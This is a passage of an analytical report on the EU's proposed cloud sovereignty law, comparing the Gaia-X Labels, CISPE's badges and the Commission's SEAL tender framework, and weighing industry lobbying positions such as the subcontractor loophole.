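The request for interoperable assurance schemes could mean only that the schemes should use the same terms and data formats, so that a buyer could compare a Gaia-X Label with a Union assurance level and a provider could enter the address of its data centre once. This would need little more than technical cooperation. The request could also mean, more ambitiously, that a national authority should accept a check that Gaia-X had already carried out. That would give a private association's findings legal weight, and the paper does not explain who would supervise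 the association or answer for its mistakes.

### The claim to be the "most advanced operational precursor"

Gaia-X calls itself "the most advanced operational precursor" to the sovereignty framework and "a natural reference point for implementation". The word "operational" is fair, because Gaia-X launched a working version of the Label and a catalogue of labelled services at its 2025 summit, and announced the first providers to reach the Label's highest level.

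The paper does not support "most advanced" with a comparison to other schemes. The French cybersecurity agency's SecNumCloud certificate is older and has included limits on non-European ownership since 2022. The European Commission also has a graded scheme, the Cloud Sovereignty Framework, which it published in October 2025 for a tender to buy cloud services for the EU institutions. According to the Commission's explanation of the framework, it used the criteria to evaluate the providers that applied. Because the framework has already helped to decide a public purchase, it has at least as good a claim to be operational as Gaia-X's scheme, though Gaia-X may be ahead in automating its checks.

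The paper's other evidence is about data sharing. Gaia-X points to Catena-X, a network through which carmakers including BMW, Volkswagen and Mercedes-Benz exchange data with suppliers. It says the network has 190 to 200 participating organisations, with about 1,000 more reported to be joining. It also cites similar projects in mobility, health and agriculture, and calls them a proof of concept for what the proposal envisages. These projects may well show that competing companies can agree on common rules for exchanging data, but they do not show that anyone can test whether a cloud provider's American parent is able to read its customers' files, which an auditor would have to establish at level 2.

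Gaia-X also says that the Commission's framework refers to its rules as a "foundational" input. The European Commission's *Cloud Sovereignty Framework* (2025) does state that its objectives draw on "Gaia-X policy rules and architecture", but "foundational" is Gaia-X's word, and the same sentence also lists a French cloud reference document and the EU's cybersecurity rules. More importantly, the framework is the tender document, not the proposal. The position paper mentions it just before comparing the Label with the proposal's four levels, so a hurried reader could easily think that the draft law itself cites Gaia-X.

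Gaia-X has been more cautious elsewhere about how closely its Label fits the Commission's criteria. In a comparison with the tender framework, it acknowledges that its basic compliance mark and Label levels 1 and 2 have "only limited coverage" of strategic, supply chain and technology sovereignty. Level 3 covers more, including data, AI and day-to-day operation. Gaia-X calls the comparison indicative because the Commission has not published the questionnaire its assessors use. The admission weakens the position paper. Gaia-X offers its experience as a lesson in preventing sovereignty washing at the lower levels, but its own lower levels barely cover some of the dependencies critics have in mind.

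### Whether the proposal has a place for outside schemes

The recognition procedure gives industry labels no formal role. The only outside certificates that count towards the criteria are European or national cybersecurity certificates, and a Gaia-X Label is neither. CISPE asks that member states recognise independently audited industry frameworks, a request that would make little sense if the draft already provided for it. Gaia-X does not openly ask for this, but it describes itself as a reference point for implementation, which suggests that it would welcome such recognition.

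The Label could still help informally. Annex III's list of evidence is only indicative, so an auditor might accept documents that a provider had gathered for its Label. This would save the provider work, but the auditor would not have to accept them. The proposal's rules on auditors' independence might also bar a firm from auditing a provider it had recently assessed for Gaia-X.

Technical standards offer Gaia-X another, perhaps more promising, way to gain influence. Gaia-X reported to its members in June that it had become an official liaison organisation to a joint committee of the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC, and to the international committee on cloud computing. Liaison organisations can contribute to drafts but not vote on them. If authorities and auditors later adopted a standard format for describing cloud services that resembled Gaia-X's, the association would gain influence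 without any amendment to the proposal.

### Statements after June

Gaia-X has mentioned the proposal since June but has not made its requests more specific. Goia's blog post, in circulation by early July, lists the proposal among the EU initiatives that need a common framework to put them into practice and presents Gaia-X as that framework, but asks for no change to the text. The association's published account of its June assembly, held four days after the press release, does not mention the proposal. It does report that, to address a practical weakness, the board had set up a group to simplify the basic compliance criteria and oversee a software tool that guides providers through their declarations.

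By autumn, the association's own future had become a more pressing subject. In a 4 October interview with El Español, *Ulrich Ahle (Gaia-X): Los espacios de datos tienen que sobrevivir* (2026), Ahle argued that data spaces, shared environments where organisations exchange data under common rules, must be able to survive once public funding ends. On 20 October Gaia-X announced a change of leadership.

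The annual summit followed in Vienna on 19 and 20 November. Leadersnet's *Gaia-X-Gipfel lockte 400 Teilnehmer aus über 30 Ländern nach Wien* (2026) counted 400 participants and reported that Gaia-X presented its plans for 2027. Gaia-X's *Draft Agenda* mentions the proposed Act only once, in the title of a half-hour parallel session on the second day, "Gaia-X Compliance Catalogue & CADA". This suggests that Gaia-X still saw its catalogue of checked services as its most concrete contribution.

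Gaia-X's plans for 2027 complicate the offer it made in June. As the summit opened, El Español's *Gaia-X relega su gran promesa de interconectar los espacios de datos* (2026) reported that the association, under a new chief executive and with European recovery funds running out, was giving lower priority to connecting data spaces. It would concentrate on bringing existing technology into everyday use and applying it to AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with some independence. The change need not affect the Label, because checking cloud services is a different job from connecting data spaces. But it does affect the broader half of the June argument, that Europe lacked interoperability across sectors and borders and that Gaia-X was best placed to supply it.

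## Certification schemes already in use: Gaia-X Labels, the CISPE framework and the Commission's own tender

Gaia-X, CISPE and the Commission were grading cloud services by their exposure to foreign control before the proposal appeared. Gaia-X issues Labels, CISPE awards badges, and the Commission scored the bidders for one of its contracts. Each has had to decide how to test a provider's ownership and whose evidence to accept. National authorities would have to make the same decisions under the proposal.

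### How a service earns a Gaia-X Label

Gaia-X gives a Label to a particular service, not to the company that sells it. Under the rules that Gaia-X released in May 2026, every service must first meet a basic set of requirements, and the three levels add to them:

- At Level 1, the provider declares that it meets the criteria. It must offer contracts under the law of a country in the European Economic Area (EEA), which consists of the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway. There is no rule on ownership or on the location of data.
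- At Level 2, outside assessors certify the cybersecurity measures, and customers must have the option of keeping all their data in the EEA.
- At Level 3, all customer data must stay in the EEA, the provider must have its head office there, and no shareholder from outside may control it. Foreign subcontractors may not have access to customer data. The provider must also be able to keep the service running with its own skills or adequate alternatives.

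A service can rank no higher than the lowest-ranked service it depends on, so an office suite that runs on Level 1 machines cannot hold a Level 3 Label. Gaia-X is stricter here than the proposal, whose general rules on subcontractors cover only the provider's direct contractors.

The Gaia-X Digital Clearing Houses run the checks free of charge. Gaia-X's *Services Showroom* lists eight operators, including CISPE and the French cloud company OVHcloud. For Levels 2 and 3, Gaia-X also promised attestations from reputable outside bodies in its *Compliance Document Marketing Summary 2024* (2024). The current rules make a large exception, accepting the provider's own declaration, even at Level 3, for any criterion where Gaia-X recognises fewer than two outside standards.

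The exception covers the Level 3 criteria on head office, foreign control, foreign subcontractors and operating autonomy. Gaia-X recognises no outside standard for foreign control, so a provider can meet that criterion for the highest Label with only its own declaration. The clearing house confirms that the declaration exists and has a valid signature, but does not check its content. If Gaia-X discovers a false statement, it marks the provider's signing key as untrusted.

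Some Label holders may have stronger evidence than the rules require. For instance, a provider with a SecNumCloud certificate has already satisfied French assessors about its ownership. Buyers can look up who vouched for each claim behind a Label, but they would have to know to check.

To make Labels obtainable in practice, Gaia-X added the chapter containing the exception in October 2025, a month before it announced the first Level 3 services. In May 2026 it suspended the requirement that an approved notary confirm outside certificates, until at least three independent notaries are available. The Level 3 security assessment is supposed to follow the top level of the EU's planned cloud certificate, but Gaia-X is using the Level 2 procedure until that certificate exists. These compromises are reasonable for a young scheme, but they suggest that national authorities could have trouble finding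 auditors experienced in testing ownership.

### Nine services and a promise of 3,000

Gaia-X presented a catalogue of labelled services at its summit in Porto in November 2025. ITdaily's *A Label for Sovereignty* counted nine Level 3 services from five providers, and Gaia-X (2025) named the same five: Cloud Temple, Thésée Datacenter, Opiquad, OVHcloud and Seeweb. All are French or Italian. Francisco Mingorance, CISPE's secretary general, said at the summit that there had been little time to award the Labels and that more companies were waiting.

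Four months earlier, CISPE (2025) had promised up to 3,000 services that met Gaia-X's requirements by that November. The two numbers measure different things, because the promise covered all three Label levels and allowed self-assessment. To take part, a provider had to declare that at least one service met at least one of seven standards. One of these was CISPE's own principles on fair software licensing, which have little to do with foreign control.

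Even on those generous terms, it is unclear how much of its promise CISPE kept. Gaia-X's June 2026 position paper, published seven months after the deadline, still cited the commitment as proof that the scheme was reaching the market, but gave no total for the services delivered. CISPE had been in a similar position with an earlier catalogue. At the demonstration described in CISPE's *First Gaia-X Federated Cloud Services Catalogue Demonstrated*, providers had declared more than 176 services, and Gaia-X expected rapid growth.

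Issuing the Labels is unlikely to be the bottleneck. CISPE hired Cloud Data Engine to run the catalogue, and the data sheet for that company's software, Gaia-X's *CDE Manager* (2026), advertises Labels within 24 hours. Recognition under the proposal could take about four months after an audit. Labels are faster mostly because a computer can confirm that a file contains a declaration, while recognition requires an official to read documents such as shareholder agreements.

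The catalogue also shows that the organisations checking services can have close ties to the companies they check. CISPE represents cloud providers, but according to ITdaily it also approved the first Level 3 services as a clearing house. OVHcloud runs a clearing house and holds a Level 3 Label. Automated checks leave little room for favouritism, but the proposal would not allow auditors to have such ties.

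### From a Label to a Union assurance level

Gaia-X says its Labels and the four Union assurance levels follow the same logic. Both do rise from a provider's own statement to a ban on foreign control. But their criteria differ enough that no Label would be sufficient for recognition.

| Gaia-X Label | Nearest Union level | What the Label already covers | What the holder would still need |
|---|---|---|---|
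| Level 1 | 1 | Provider's declaration; contracts under European law | Customer data in the EU by default; an EU statement of conformity; a guarantee on the reporting of software flaws if under third-country control |
| Level 2 | 1, or 2 with much more evidence | Outside certificates for cybersecurity; option to keep data in the EEA | For level 2: an independent audit, staff in the EU, a full list of software components, limits on AI training, and safeguards against any foreign owner |
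| Level 3 | 3 | Head office and data in the EEA; no control from outside it | An independent audit, including of ownership; staff who are EU citizens; the software and AI conditions of level 2 |
| None | 4 | No equivalent | A "high" cybersecurity certificate; proof that no third country controls the software's development |

A US-owned provider could hold a Gaia-X Level 2 Label and fail the audit for Union level 2. The Label requires the provider to have lawyers review a government's request for data, to tell the customer about the request when the law permits, and to limit what it discloses. Union level 2 would require proof that the provider could not comply with a foreign request, and these procedures would not prove that.

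At their highest levels, Gaia-X and the Commission's proposal define control in almost the same way, but the proposal would require auditors to trace a provider's owners, whereas Gaia-X can accept a declaration. A provider with a Gaia-X Level 3 Label would fail Union level 3 if it employed one administrator without EU citizenship. A Norwegian provider can hold the Label because Norway is in the EEA, but it might fail Union level 3 unless the EEA also adopted the new law.

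Documents a provider gathered for the Label could still save it some work in an audit, but they would help least with ownership, for which it may not have had to collect any.

### Gaia-X's record and the case of Catena-X

Gaia-X's history has made some observers wary of giving it a larger role. According to E3 Magazine, the German and French economy ministries announced the project in October 2019, and the association followed in January 2021. The two governments presented the project jointly in 2020. Seven companies, including the French cloud provider Scaleway, built a prototype that let users search for cloud services matching their needs (Gronlier, 2020, *GAIA-X Catalogue search engine*). The catalogue that could filter services by Label came more than five years after that prototype.

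The association soon admitted American companies, including Amazon, Microsoft and Google, and Chinese ones, including Huawei and Alibaba. In November 2021 Scaleway announced that it would leave, complaining that the project had come to reinforce the market's existing imbalance. Other critics have called Gaia-X dead or said that it only produces documents, because customers still cannot buy a European rival to Amazon's cloud services under the Gaia-X name.

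Gaia-X's defenders reply that it sets rules and was never meant to build a cloud. Its mission statement supports them, but on the same web page Gaia-X offers members control over their data "through a decentralized cloud infrastructure", which could have led people to expect a cloud. The reply also doesn't answer Scaleway's complaint, because companies that benefit from weak rules can harm a body that sets rules as much as one that builds a cloud.

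Catena-X, the carmakers' data network, is the main evidence that companies will adopt Gaia-X's rules. To calculate the carbon footprint of a new model, a carmaker needs a figure from its seat supplier, which in turn needs one from its foam supplier. None of them wants to reveal its costs or other customers. A network with common rules on identity and permitted use lets each company share only the figure that the next one needs.

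The network has about 200 participants and will grow about sixfold if the roughly 1,000 companies that Gaia-X reported as joining in June 2026 all complete the process. It is still small compared with the many thousands of firms that supply the car industry, and the figures do not measure how much data the participants exchange.

Carmakers can require the companies they do business with to join Catena-X, an advantage Gaia-X lacks elsewhere. Public buyers could have a similar influence on cloud providers if the proposal became law. But Gaia-X credits Catena-X with applying Gaia-X's governance and trust principles, not its Labels, so the network's growth is poor evidence of demand for graded cloud services.

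### CISPE's two badges

Alongside its work for Gaia-X, CISPE has built its own framework, which it published in April (CISPE, 2026). The framework also assesses individual services, but it has no levels. A service either passes or fails, and it can pass in two ways.

The Sovereign badge is for services whose provider is owned, managed and legally based in one jurisdiction, and whose data and control systems are under exclusive control there. Resellers cannot obtain it for another company's uncertified product. The provider chooses the jurisdiction, so a Canadian company could in principle offer a service that is sovereign in Canada. A European buyer would have to check which country the badge refers to.

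The Resilient badge is for services that rely on foreign companies or technology. It requires encryption with customer-managed keys, a demonstrated way to reach the data if a foreign government intervenes, and the ability to rebuild the service with another provider. CISPE considers the resulting control comparable to that of a sovereign service, but acknowledges that customers have to take extra steps and may pay more. A customer that never tests its backup may still be unable to switch providers.

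The Resilient badge's reliance on the customer makes it an awkward match for the proposal, because Union level 2 would make a foreign-owned provider responsible for the safeguards, whatever precautions the customer takes. The Sovereign badge is closer to level 3.

Fourteen European companies sit on the committee that wrote the CISPE framework's criteria. In February 2025, CISPE changed its bylaws to deny hyperscalers a vote or any position of influence. This answers critics' objection to Gaia-X, but it has also let European providers define sovereignty in terms that suit their own products. BYCYB, a French certification body that advised CISPE on the framework, hopes to be among the first to certify services under it, according to one of its managers in CISPE's *Verifiably Sovereign* (2026).

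By the launch on 23 April, providers had self-declared more than 40 services, with independent certification to follow within six months. At the end of June, according to CISPE's *Four European operators put digital sovereignty to the test* (2026), four more companies joined on the same terms and received a "Declared" badge for six months while they arranged an audit. One was Thésée Datacenter, which already had a Level 3 service in the Gaia-X catalogue. If the six-month limit also applied to the first services, their deadline was in late October. The number of services that passed an audit would be better evidence than the number declared, because it would show how many European providers can prove what they advertise.

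### The Commission's own tender

The Commission has tested graded sovereignty in its own procurement. In October 2025 it invited bids to supply EU institutions with sovereign cloud services for six years (European Commission, *The Commission moves forward on cloud sovereignty*, 2025). The contracts are worth up to €180 million in total.

The Commission wrote the Cloud Sovereignty Framework to compare the bidders. Its eight objectives cover strategy, exposure to foreign law, the handling of data and AI, daily operations, suppliers, technology, security and the environment. Each bidder receives a Sovereignty Effectiveness Assurance Level (SEAL) from 0 to 4 and an overall score based on 48 criteria, according to the European Commission's *Sovereign Cloud Framework explained* (2026).

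The buyer chooses the minimum SEAL, according to *EU CSF* by the software architecture project arc42. This minimum limits how far a provider can offset a serious weakness in its overall score. For example, a provider might use an excellent environmental record to make up for points lost on foreign jurisdiction.

The Commission required SEAL-2, at which a service complies with EU law without the customer having to add technical protection for its data. At SEAL-3, suppliers outside the EU cannot disrupt the service. SEAL-4 demands a complete EU supply chain, from chips to software, and none of the winners reached it. The European Commission's *Commission advances cloud sovereignty through strategic procurement* (2026) named the four winners on 17 April:

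| Winner | Partners | Technology | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Post Telecom (Luxembourg) | OVHcloud, Clever Cloud | Developed by the partners | SEAL-3 |
| STACKIT (Germany) | None named | Its own | SEAL-3 |
| Scaleway (France) | None named | Its own | SEAL-3 |
| Proximus (Belgium) | S3NS, Clarence, Mistral | Based on Google Cloud, operated only by EU companies | SEAL-2 |

S3NS, a joint venture between Google Cloud and the French defence company Thales, caused the controversy. ITPro put the American connection in its headline, *European Commission awards digital sovereignty contracts, backs Google Cloud involvement*. The Next Web's *EU awards its €180 million sovereign cloud contract to four European providers* (2026) took the award as a signal that foreign technology can count as sovereign if its governance is strict enough. The European Commission drew the same conclusion and presented it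 as a success.

Whether the Commission was right depends on whether the buyer is more worried about US authorities obtaining its data or about losing the service. If only EU companies operate the machines and Google cannot reach the data, an American warrant served on Google should produce no data. Losing the service is harder to guard against, because it depends on Google's software. If US export controls stopped the updates, the operators could keep running the existing version for a time, but it would gradually become less secure.

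The Commission's grades reflect this difference, since SEAL-2 concerns data and SEAL-3 concerns disruption. But the Commission announced that the winners "cannot be blocked by a non-EU third party", even though Proximus did not reach SEAL-3, the level that would establish this.

Heise online's *Sharp criticism of the EU framework for cloud sovereignty* reported, well before the award, CISPE's argument that customers could not tell from the framework how much control they were getting. CISPE recommended Gaia-X's Level 3 Label instead. When it launched its badges six days after the award, CISPE again called the official assessment method opaque. The Commission addressed part of this criticism on 1 June by publishing guidance that defines each of the 48 criteria and explains the scoring. CISPE was also promoting a competing scheme, although one of the winners, Clever Cloud, sits on CISPE's sovereignty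 committee.

The framework's levels do not match those in the proposal, which the Commission published two days after the guidance. SEAL-3 depends heavily on whose technology a service uses, while Union level 3 depends mainly on who controls the provider and allows licensed foreign software. The S3NS service, which reached only SEAL-2, might therefore qualify for Union level 3 if Google's stake and contracts did not amount to control. SEAL-4 requires European chips, but Union level 4 has no rule on hardware. The Gaia-X Label also has a level 3, so a provider advertising "level 3" could soon be referring to any of the three schemes.

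The tender is nevertheless the best evidence so far that a public buyer can grade sovereignty and still attract capable suppliers. The Commission completed it in about six months, and three of the four winners use their own technology. One winner, Scaleway, had left Gaia-X. But the Commission is a large buyer with specialist staff, and it restricted the competition to providers already registered in its purchasing system. A small town would rely on someone else's assessment, as the proposal intends.

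### The earlier fight over EUCS

EU governments have argued about ownership rules for cloud services before, while negotiating a cybersecurity certificate called EUCS. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, published a first draft in December 2020. It was meant to create one certificate valid throughout the EU instead of a different one in each country.

Later drafts required providers of the most sensitive services to have their head office in the EU and to be protected from the laws of non-EU countries. France, whose SecNumCloud certificate has similar rules, wanted these requirements. The Netherlands and several other countries objected that the requirements would shut out American providers on political grounds. A 2024 draft removed them, which satisfied the objectors but not France.

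Marcelin reported in a December 2025 briefing that member states had still not agreed on what a sovereign cloud should be. He cited the EU Institute for Security Studies, which found that their differences were blocking the certificate and delaying other initiatives. He also cited a parliamentary committee report, which concluded that the discussions "have not brought any results". As a result, Gaia-X's Level 3 Label still lacks the separate security assessment that it was supposed to take from EUCS.

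Under the proposal, the Union assurance levels would cover ownership and foreign control, and EUCS would cover only security. That could make EUCS easier to adopt, but the governments that could not agree on ownership rules for it would still have to agree on them in the Council, this time as part of a law governing what their own public bodies buy.

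## Position statements from European cloud and software suppliers

European cloud companies told the Commission what they wanted well before it published the proposal. On 17 March 2026, CISPE sent a letter to Henna Virkkunen, the executive vice-president in charge of the proposal, before her roundtable with the industry. CISPE's *Put Cloud Sovereignty, Resilience, and Fair Competition at the Heart of CADA* (2026) refers to both 24 chief executives and 25 companies. These companies would gain from rules that steer public money towards European providers, which hold about 15% of the European market according to heise's *Cloud* (2026).

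CISPE's *Joint Call for a Sovereign and Resilient European Cloud Policy* (2026) warns that a law enabling sovereignty washing could defeat its own purpose. The letter's signatories object that hyperscalers advertise European data centres and security certificates while remaining subject to the CLOUD Act. According to heise, Microsoft admitted to the French Senate in 2025 that it could not guarantee data sovereignty for its European customers.

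The signatories set out five principles, and the Commission followed some of them in part:

| What the suppliers asked for in March | What the June proposal contains |
|---|---|
| Define sovereignty by control, not by presence in the EU or security certificates | Control decides access to levels 3 and 4, but not to levels 1 and 2 |
| Where sovereignty is not feasible, ensure resilience through customer-controlled encryption, portable data and a way back out | Level 2 safeguards against foreign access and disruption, with no mention of customer-held keys |
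| Reserve a share of public contracts for European providers, or at least apply "Buy European – Ensure Resilience – or Explain" | No reserved share; a 25% objective for innovative SMEs of any nationality; limited credit for European technology |
| Support competition, interoperability and federated European clouds, and prevent anti-competitive bundling of AI and cloud services | A EuroCloud Federation for public bodies only; no article on bundling |
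| Give the European ecosystem priority in taxpayer-funded investment | Research programmes for European technology; no ownership condition for strategic data centre projects |

The EuroCloud Federation could take business from the signatories. It would let public bodies share computing capacity they own, charging no more than the cost of sharing it, and private companies could not take part directly. A ministry with spare servers could then host files for a city that might otherwise have hired a European provider.

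An earlier industry appeal, the *European Sovereign Cloud Pledge*, had asked for less than the March letter. On procurement, it asked for rules ensuring that public bodies process sensitive data on sovereign services from the EU. Levels 3 and 4 come close to granting this, so a supplier disappointed that the proposal falls short of the March letter could still be fairly content with it as a response to the pledge.

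### Which levels deserve the word "sovereign"

In its statement of 4 June, CISPE praised level 3 and above as strong definitions of sovereignty that align with its own framework. CISPE did not mention the exception for associated third countries, whose providers could reach level 3 but not obtain its Sovereign badge for the EU.

CISPE called levels 1 and 2 "confusing and non-sensical", complained that almost any vendor seemed able to meet them, and asked that nobody call services at those levels sovereign. CISPE is broadly right about level 1, where providers assess themselves and the main conditions concern location. Dario Maisto, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, also expects hyperscalers to reach level 1, according to the news article *EU's cloud sovereignty push leaves room for US hyperscalers* (2026). But "almost any vendor" is an exaggeration for level 2, because it is doubtful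 that any US-owned provider could pass the audit.

The name matters commercially because most public-sector business would fall into the lower levels. The same article cites the Commission's impact assessment, which puts 70% of existing public-sector workloads at level 1, 20% at level 2, 9% at level 3 and 1% at level 4. If a US company could sell a level 1 service as sovereign, CISPE's European members would lose their main selling point in the largest part of the market.

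In a written answer to the Parliament on 23 March, Virkkunen (2026) said that the Act would provide "a harmonised definition of sovereign cloud and AI computing services". Electron Libre's *72 mentions of “sovereignty,” zero definitions* counted 72 uses of "sovereign" or "sovereignty" in the proposal, but the definitions in Article 2 include neither word. The articles grade services by "Union assurance level", although the whole scheme is called a "cloud computing sovereignty framework". No article would stop a provider from advertising a level 1 service as sovereign.

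The financial statement attached to the proposal comes closer to defining sovereign services. In it, the European Commission describes them as "outside of the reach of third-country policies" that could lead to data access or interruptions. Level 1 would not guarantee this protection. Yet the same document uses the name "Union repository of recognised sovereign services" for a central repository that would also list level 1 services. This inconsistency supports CISPE's complaint better than anything in CISPE's own statement.

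CISPE had taken a similar position on the Commission's tender framework. TechRadar's *EU efforts to reduce reliance on US hyperscalers under fire* quotes a CISPE spokesperson saying "you are either sovereign or you are not". The spokesperson also acknowledged that other safeguards can give many customers enough control. CISPE can therefore accept a level 2 if it has a different name. Lawmakers could meet that request by adding one sentence that limits the word "sovereign" to levels 3 and 4.

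### Whether buyers would have to look for a European or open-source service

CISPE also objects that a public authority would not have to check whether a European service exists before paying a provider controlled from outside Europe. Article 30 confirms this, since a city that needs level 1 could buy any recognised service without first searching the market. It would have to search only if it wanted an exemption, and then only for a recognised service, which need not be European. Article 32 would give credit for European technology, but only in tenders for innovative cloud services and AI systems, and only after bids had been submitted. Article 33 would have authorities "promote" market consultations and contacts with European SMEs, but would not require them to check for a European service.

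By June, CISPE had reduced its March request for a reserved share of contracts to what it called a duty to look. It stressed that this was not a duty to prefer, which others could see as a barrier to trade. The new request is easier to defend but might change little. CISPE worries that assessments will become a "rubber-stamp" exercise for IT departments that want to keep their current supplier. Those departments could also write that they had looked and found nothing suitable, unless somebody reviewed their reasons.

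SUSE wants buyers to look for open-source software instead. In a SUSE blog post of 3 June, Andreas Prins, who leads the company's digital sovereignty work, proposes that an authority determine whether a qualified open-source product exists before it spends public money on a proprietary one. The authority would have to document its assessment so that others could audit it. The burden of justification would fall on "the choice that creates dependency, not the choice that avoids it". For example, a school authority renewing its licence for a proprietary office suite would have to explain why no open-source suite would do, but one switching to open source would not have to justify the switch. Article 41 as drafted would not require an explanation in either case.

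SUSE could have cited recital 84 of the European Commission's proposal in support of its rule, but did not. The recital refers to "the obligations to conduct an open-source assessment", but no article contains such an obligation. The phrase may be left over from a stricter draft. Lawmakers could present adding the assessment to Article 41 as bringing the article into line with the recital.

Parts of the post are closer to advertising for SUSE's products. In it, SUSE claims that European sovereignty becomes real only if the architecture is open source. Open code does help if a supplier cuts off service, because customers can keep running and maintaining the software without that supplier, but it doesn't help against a US warrant if an American company hosts the software and can read the data.

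The two requests would favour different suppliers. A proprietary service from a French company would satisfy CISPE's rule but need justification under SUSE's. An open-source product from Red Hat, SUSE's American competitor, would satisfy SUSE's rule, but CISPE's would require the buyer to look for a European alternative first. If lawmakers adopted both, an authority would have to explain buying any service that was not both European and open source.

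Two large European providers that made their own statements wanted more than a duty to look. IONOS, a German hosting and cloud company, complained in *EU's cloud sovereignty push leaves room for US hyperscalers* that the Commission's package concentrates on supply and that the demand side "is missing". The proposal has a chapter called "Demand-side measures", so it would be fairer to say that the measures are too weak. IONOS wants the public sector to act as an anchor customer, with contracts large and steady enough to justify a provider's investment.

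IONOS accepts that Europe will keep relying on Nvidia and AMD for AI chips, provided that data stay under European law, European companies run the services and no foreign authority can reach the data. These conditions suit a company that competes with American clouds but needs American chips. IONOS also lobbies on the proposal in Berlin. In its German lobby register entry, *Sicherstellung, dass durch den Europäischen Cloud and AI Development Act (CADA)* (2026), it declared that it wants rules that strengthen the European cloud and AI ecosystem.

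The French provider OVHcloud said in the same news article that the proposal was "a step in the right direction" but must not leave too much room for exceptions. It asked for a "genuine European preference", a kind of rule CISPE had avoided requesting in June. OVHcloud, a partner in one of the winning bids for the Commission's own sovereign cloud tender, cited that tender as evidence that public buyers can act without waiting for a new law.

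### What auditors would check and publish

CISPE criticises the proposal for assessing sovereignty "at company rather than service level". Later it says only that the text is unclear on this point, which is more accurate. The title of Article 17 refers to recognising providers, and a provider would apply to be recognised "as offering" a level. But later in the article "the audited service" receives recognition, and Articles 20 and 22 also refer to audits and a repository of services. The text therefore gives little support, at levels 2 to 4, to CISPE's claim that the repository would list services "never individually checked".

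It is unclear how much a single audit could cover. A provider might present its storage, database and AI tools as one service and receive one grade for all of them, even if the database ran on another company's machines. The Commission could settle this in the detailed audit rules that Article 20 would let it adopt.

CISPE is right that the proposal does not provide for publishing detailed audit results. The provider would give the audit report to the national authority, and the public would see only the outcome in the repository. A level 1 provider would have to publish its statement of conformity, so buyers could read the self-declaration behind the weakest grade but not the independent findings behind the stronger ones. Publishing whole reports could expose business secrets or security weaknesses, and Article 20 would require auditors to keep such information confidential. CISPE asks only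 for controls, metrics and scores. Publishing these would avoid most of that risk and bring the official scheme closer to the one CISPE runs.

Under the draft, a provider would apply for sovereign status to the authority where it is established, so the same country would normally grant the designation and enforce it. CISPE misreads this, saying that any EU country could designate a vendor but only the country of the vendor's European headquarters could enforce the decision. CISPE wants other countries to be able to challenge designations, but Article 17 already lets them object before recognition and refer a dispute to the Commission. CISPE also wants individual vendors to have a similar right, which would be new. Competitors often know the market well enough to spot a false claim, though they could also use objections to delay a rival. CISPE's worry that enforcement would fall heavily on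 a few countries is reasonable, because large providers' head offices are not spread evenly across the EU.

### The subcontractor loophole

CISPE's most serious criticism is that a European intermediary could "launder" a foreign-controlled service into a recognised one. Suppose a tax office needs storage at level 3. A Belgian reseller with European owners and staff offers it under its own name, but the files sit on machines in Frankfurt that a US hyperscaler's German subsidiary owns and runs. The tax office has a contract only with the reseller. The rules on establishment and third-country control cover only the provider and its subcontractors, so whether the offer can qualify for level 3 depends on whether the hyperscaler is a "subcontractor".

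Annex II (in the European Commission's *Annexes to the Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026)) counts only direct contractors as subcontractors. If a Belgian reseller rents machines from a Dutch wholesaler, which rents them from a hyperscaler, the wholesaler is a subcontractor but the hyperscaler is not, even though the reseller still uses the hyperscaler's machines. At level 3, the reseller could also rent directly from the hyperscaler, encrypt the files and argue that the hyperscaler never needs sensitive information.

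| The hyperscaler's position | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Contracts with the reseller and may need sensitive information | Must prove its safeguards | Excluded |
| Contracts with the reseller but never needs such information | Must prove its safeguards | Escapes the ban on third-country control, but must still prove the level 2 safeguards |
| Contracts only with the wholesaler | Escapes the subcontractor rules | Escapes the subcontractor rules |

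CISPE treats these cases as one. It describes a foreign subcontractor without direct access to sensitive data as a problem at levels 2, 3 and 4, but the definition at level 2 does not depend on access to data. The wholesaler case is worse, since neither the ban nor the safeguards would apply to the company that runs the machines.

Other criteria might still exclude the hyperscaler. The level 3 ban on foreign-controlled support applies at every tier of subcontracting, and an auditor could reasonably regard running the machines as operational support. The auditor might also find that the reseller's dependence on one American supplier amounts to third-country control. But both findings depend on the auditor's interpretation, so CISPE is right to want the definition changed.

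Lawmakers could extend the definition to subcontractors further down the chain, using the wording of the support rule. Without some limit, providers would then have to investigate very minor suppliers. Limiting the definition to companies that can read customer data or interrupt the service would include the hyperscaler but not the firm that cleans the data centre. Gaia-X and CISPE already apply stricter rules to underlying or resold services in their own schemes. The change would help European companies with their own data centres and hurt those that resell American capacity.

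### CISPE's warning of 1 July

Four weeks after praising level 3, CISPE warned that the proposal would increase dependence on US technology because most independent providers could not meet its sovereignty conditions. According to Lauwereys, the Commission replied that sovereignty depends on whether the service's technology and innovation were designed, developed and manufactured in Europe, not on the provider's nationality.

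The Commission's reply fits the award criteria in Article 32 much better than the assurance levels, which depend on who controls the provider and not on its hardware. Under Article 32, a Dutch-owned provider that ran American software on American servers might earn few points, while a US company that developed its service in Munich could earn some. The reply therefore does little to reassure the providers CISPE was speaking for.

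No one knows how many providers could qualify, because no auditor has applied Annex II yet. The Gaia-X and CISPE schemes include few services, which is consistent with CISPE's claim of "most" but does not prove it.

A small European host would easily pass the ownership test for level 3 but could fail others, such as the citizenship rule for staff. Source-code audits of American software would need the vendor's cooperation, and the vendor would have little reason to help a minor customer. The host would also have to spread the cost of its own audits over fewer customers than a hyperscaler would.

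Strict conditions could increase dependence on US technology. If too few services reached level 3, authorities could invoke the exemption for missing supply and buy an American service with no recognition. They could also turn to joint ventures built on American technology. Maisto cites S3NS, the partnership between Thales and Google, as an example of a venture that might win level 3 contracts.

CISPE's June and July positions are compatible if hyperscalers qualify too easily at the lower levels and small European providers fail at the higher ones. But if almost any vendor could meet levels 1 and 2, independent European providers could too, and the Commission estimates that those levels cover 90% of public-sector workloads. SMEs would receive level 1 recognition automatically. Oddly, CISPE also called level 3 "robust" in June without mentioning that much of its own industry might fail it.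 Closing the subcontractor loophole would make level 3 even harder to meet for European providers that rely on American suppliers. The two statements are easiest to reconcile if CISPE wants a strict ownership test and lighter conditions on everything else, which would favour its European members.

### Eurosmart and Nextcloud on certification and private companies

Eurosmart, the digital security association, gave lawmakers far more specific proposals than Gaia-X or CISPE did. Its paper, *Making CADA Deliver*, contains 20 amendments with replacement wording. Eurosmart's members stand to gain from any rule that increases demand for certified products and expert audits.

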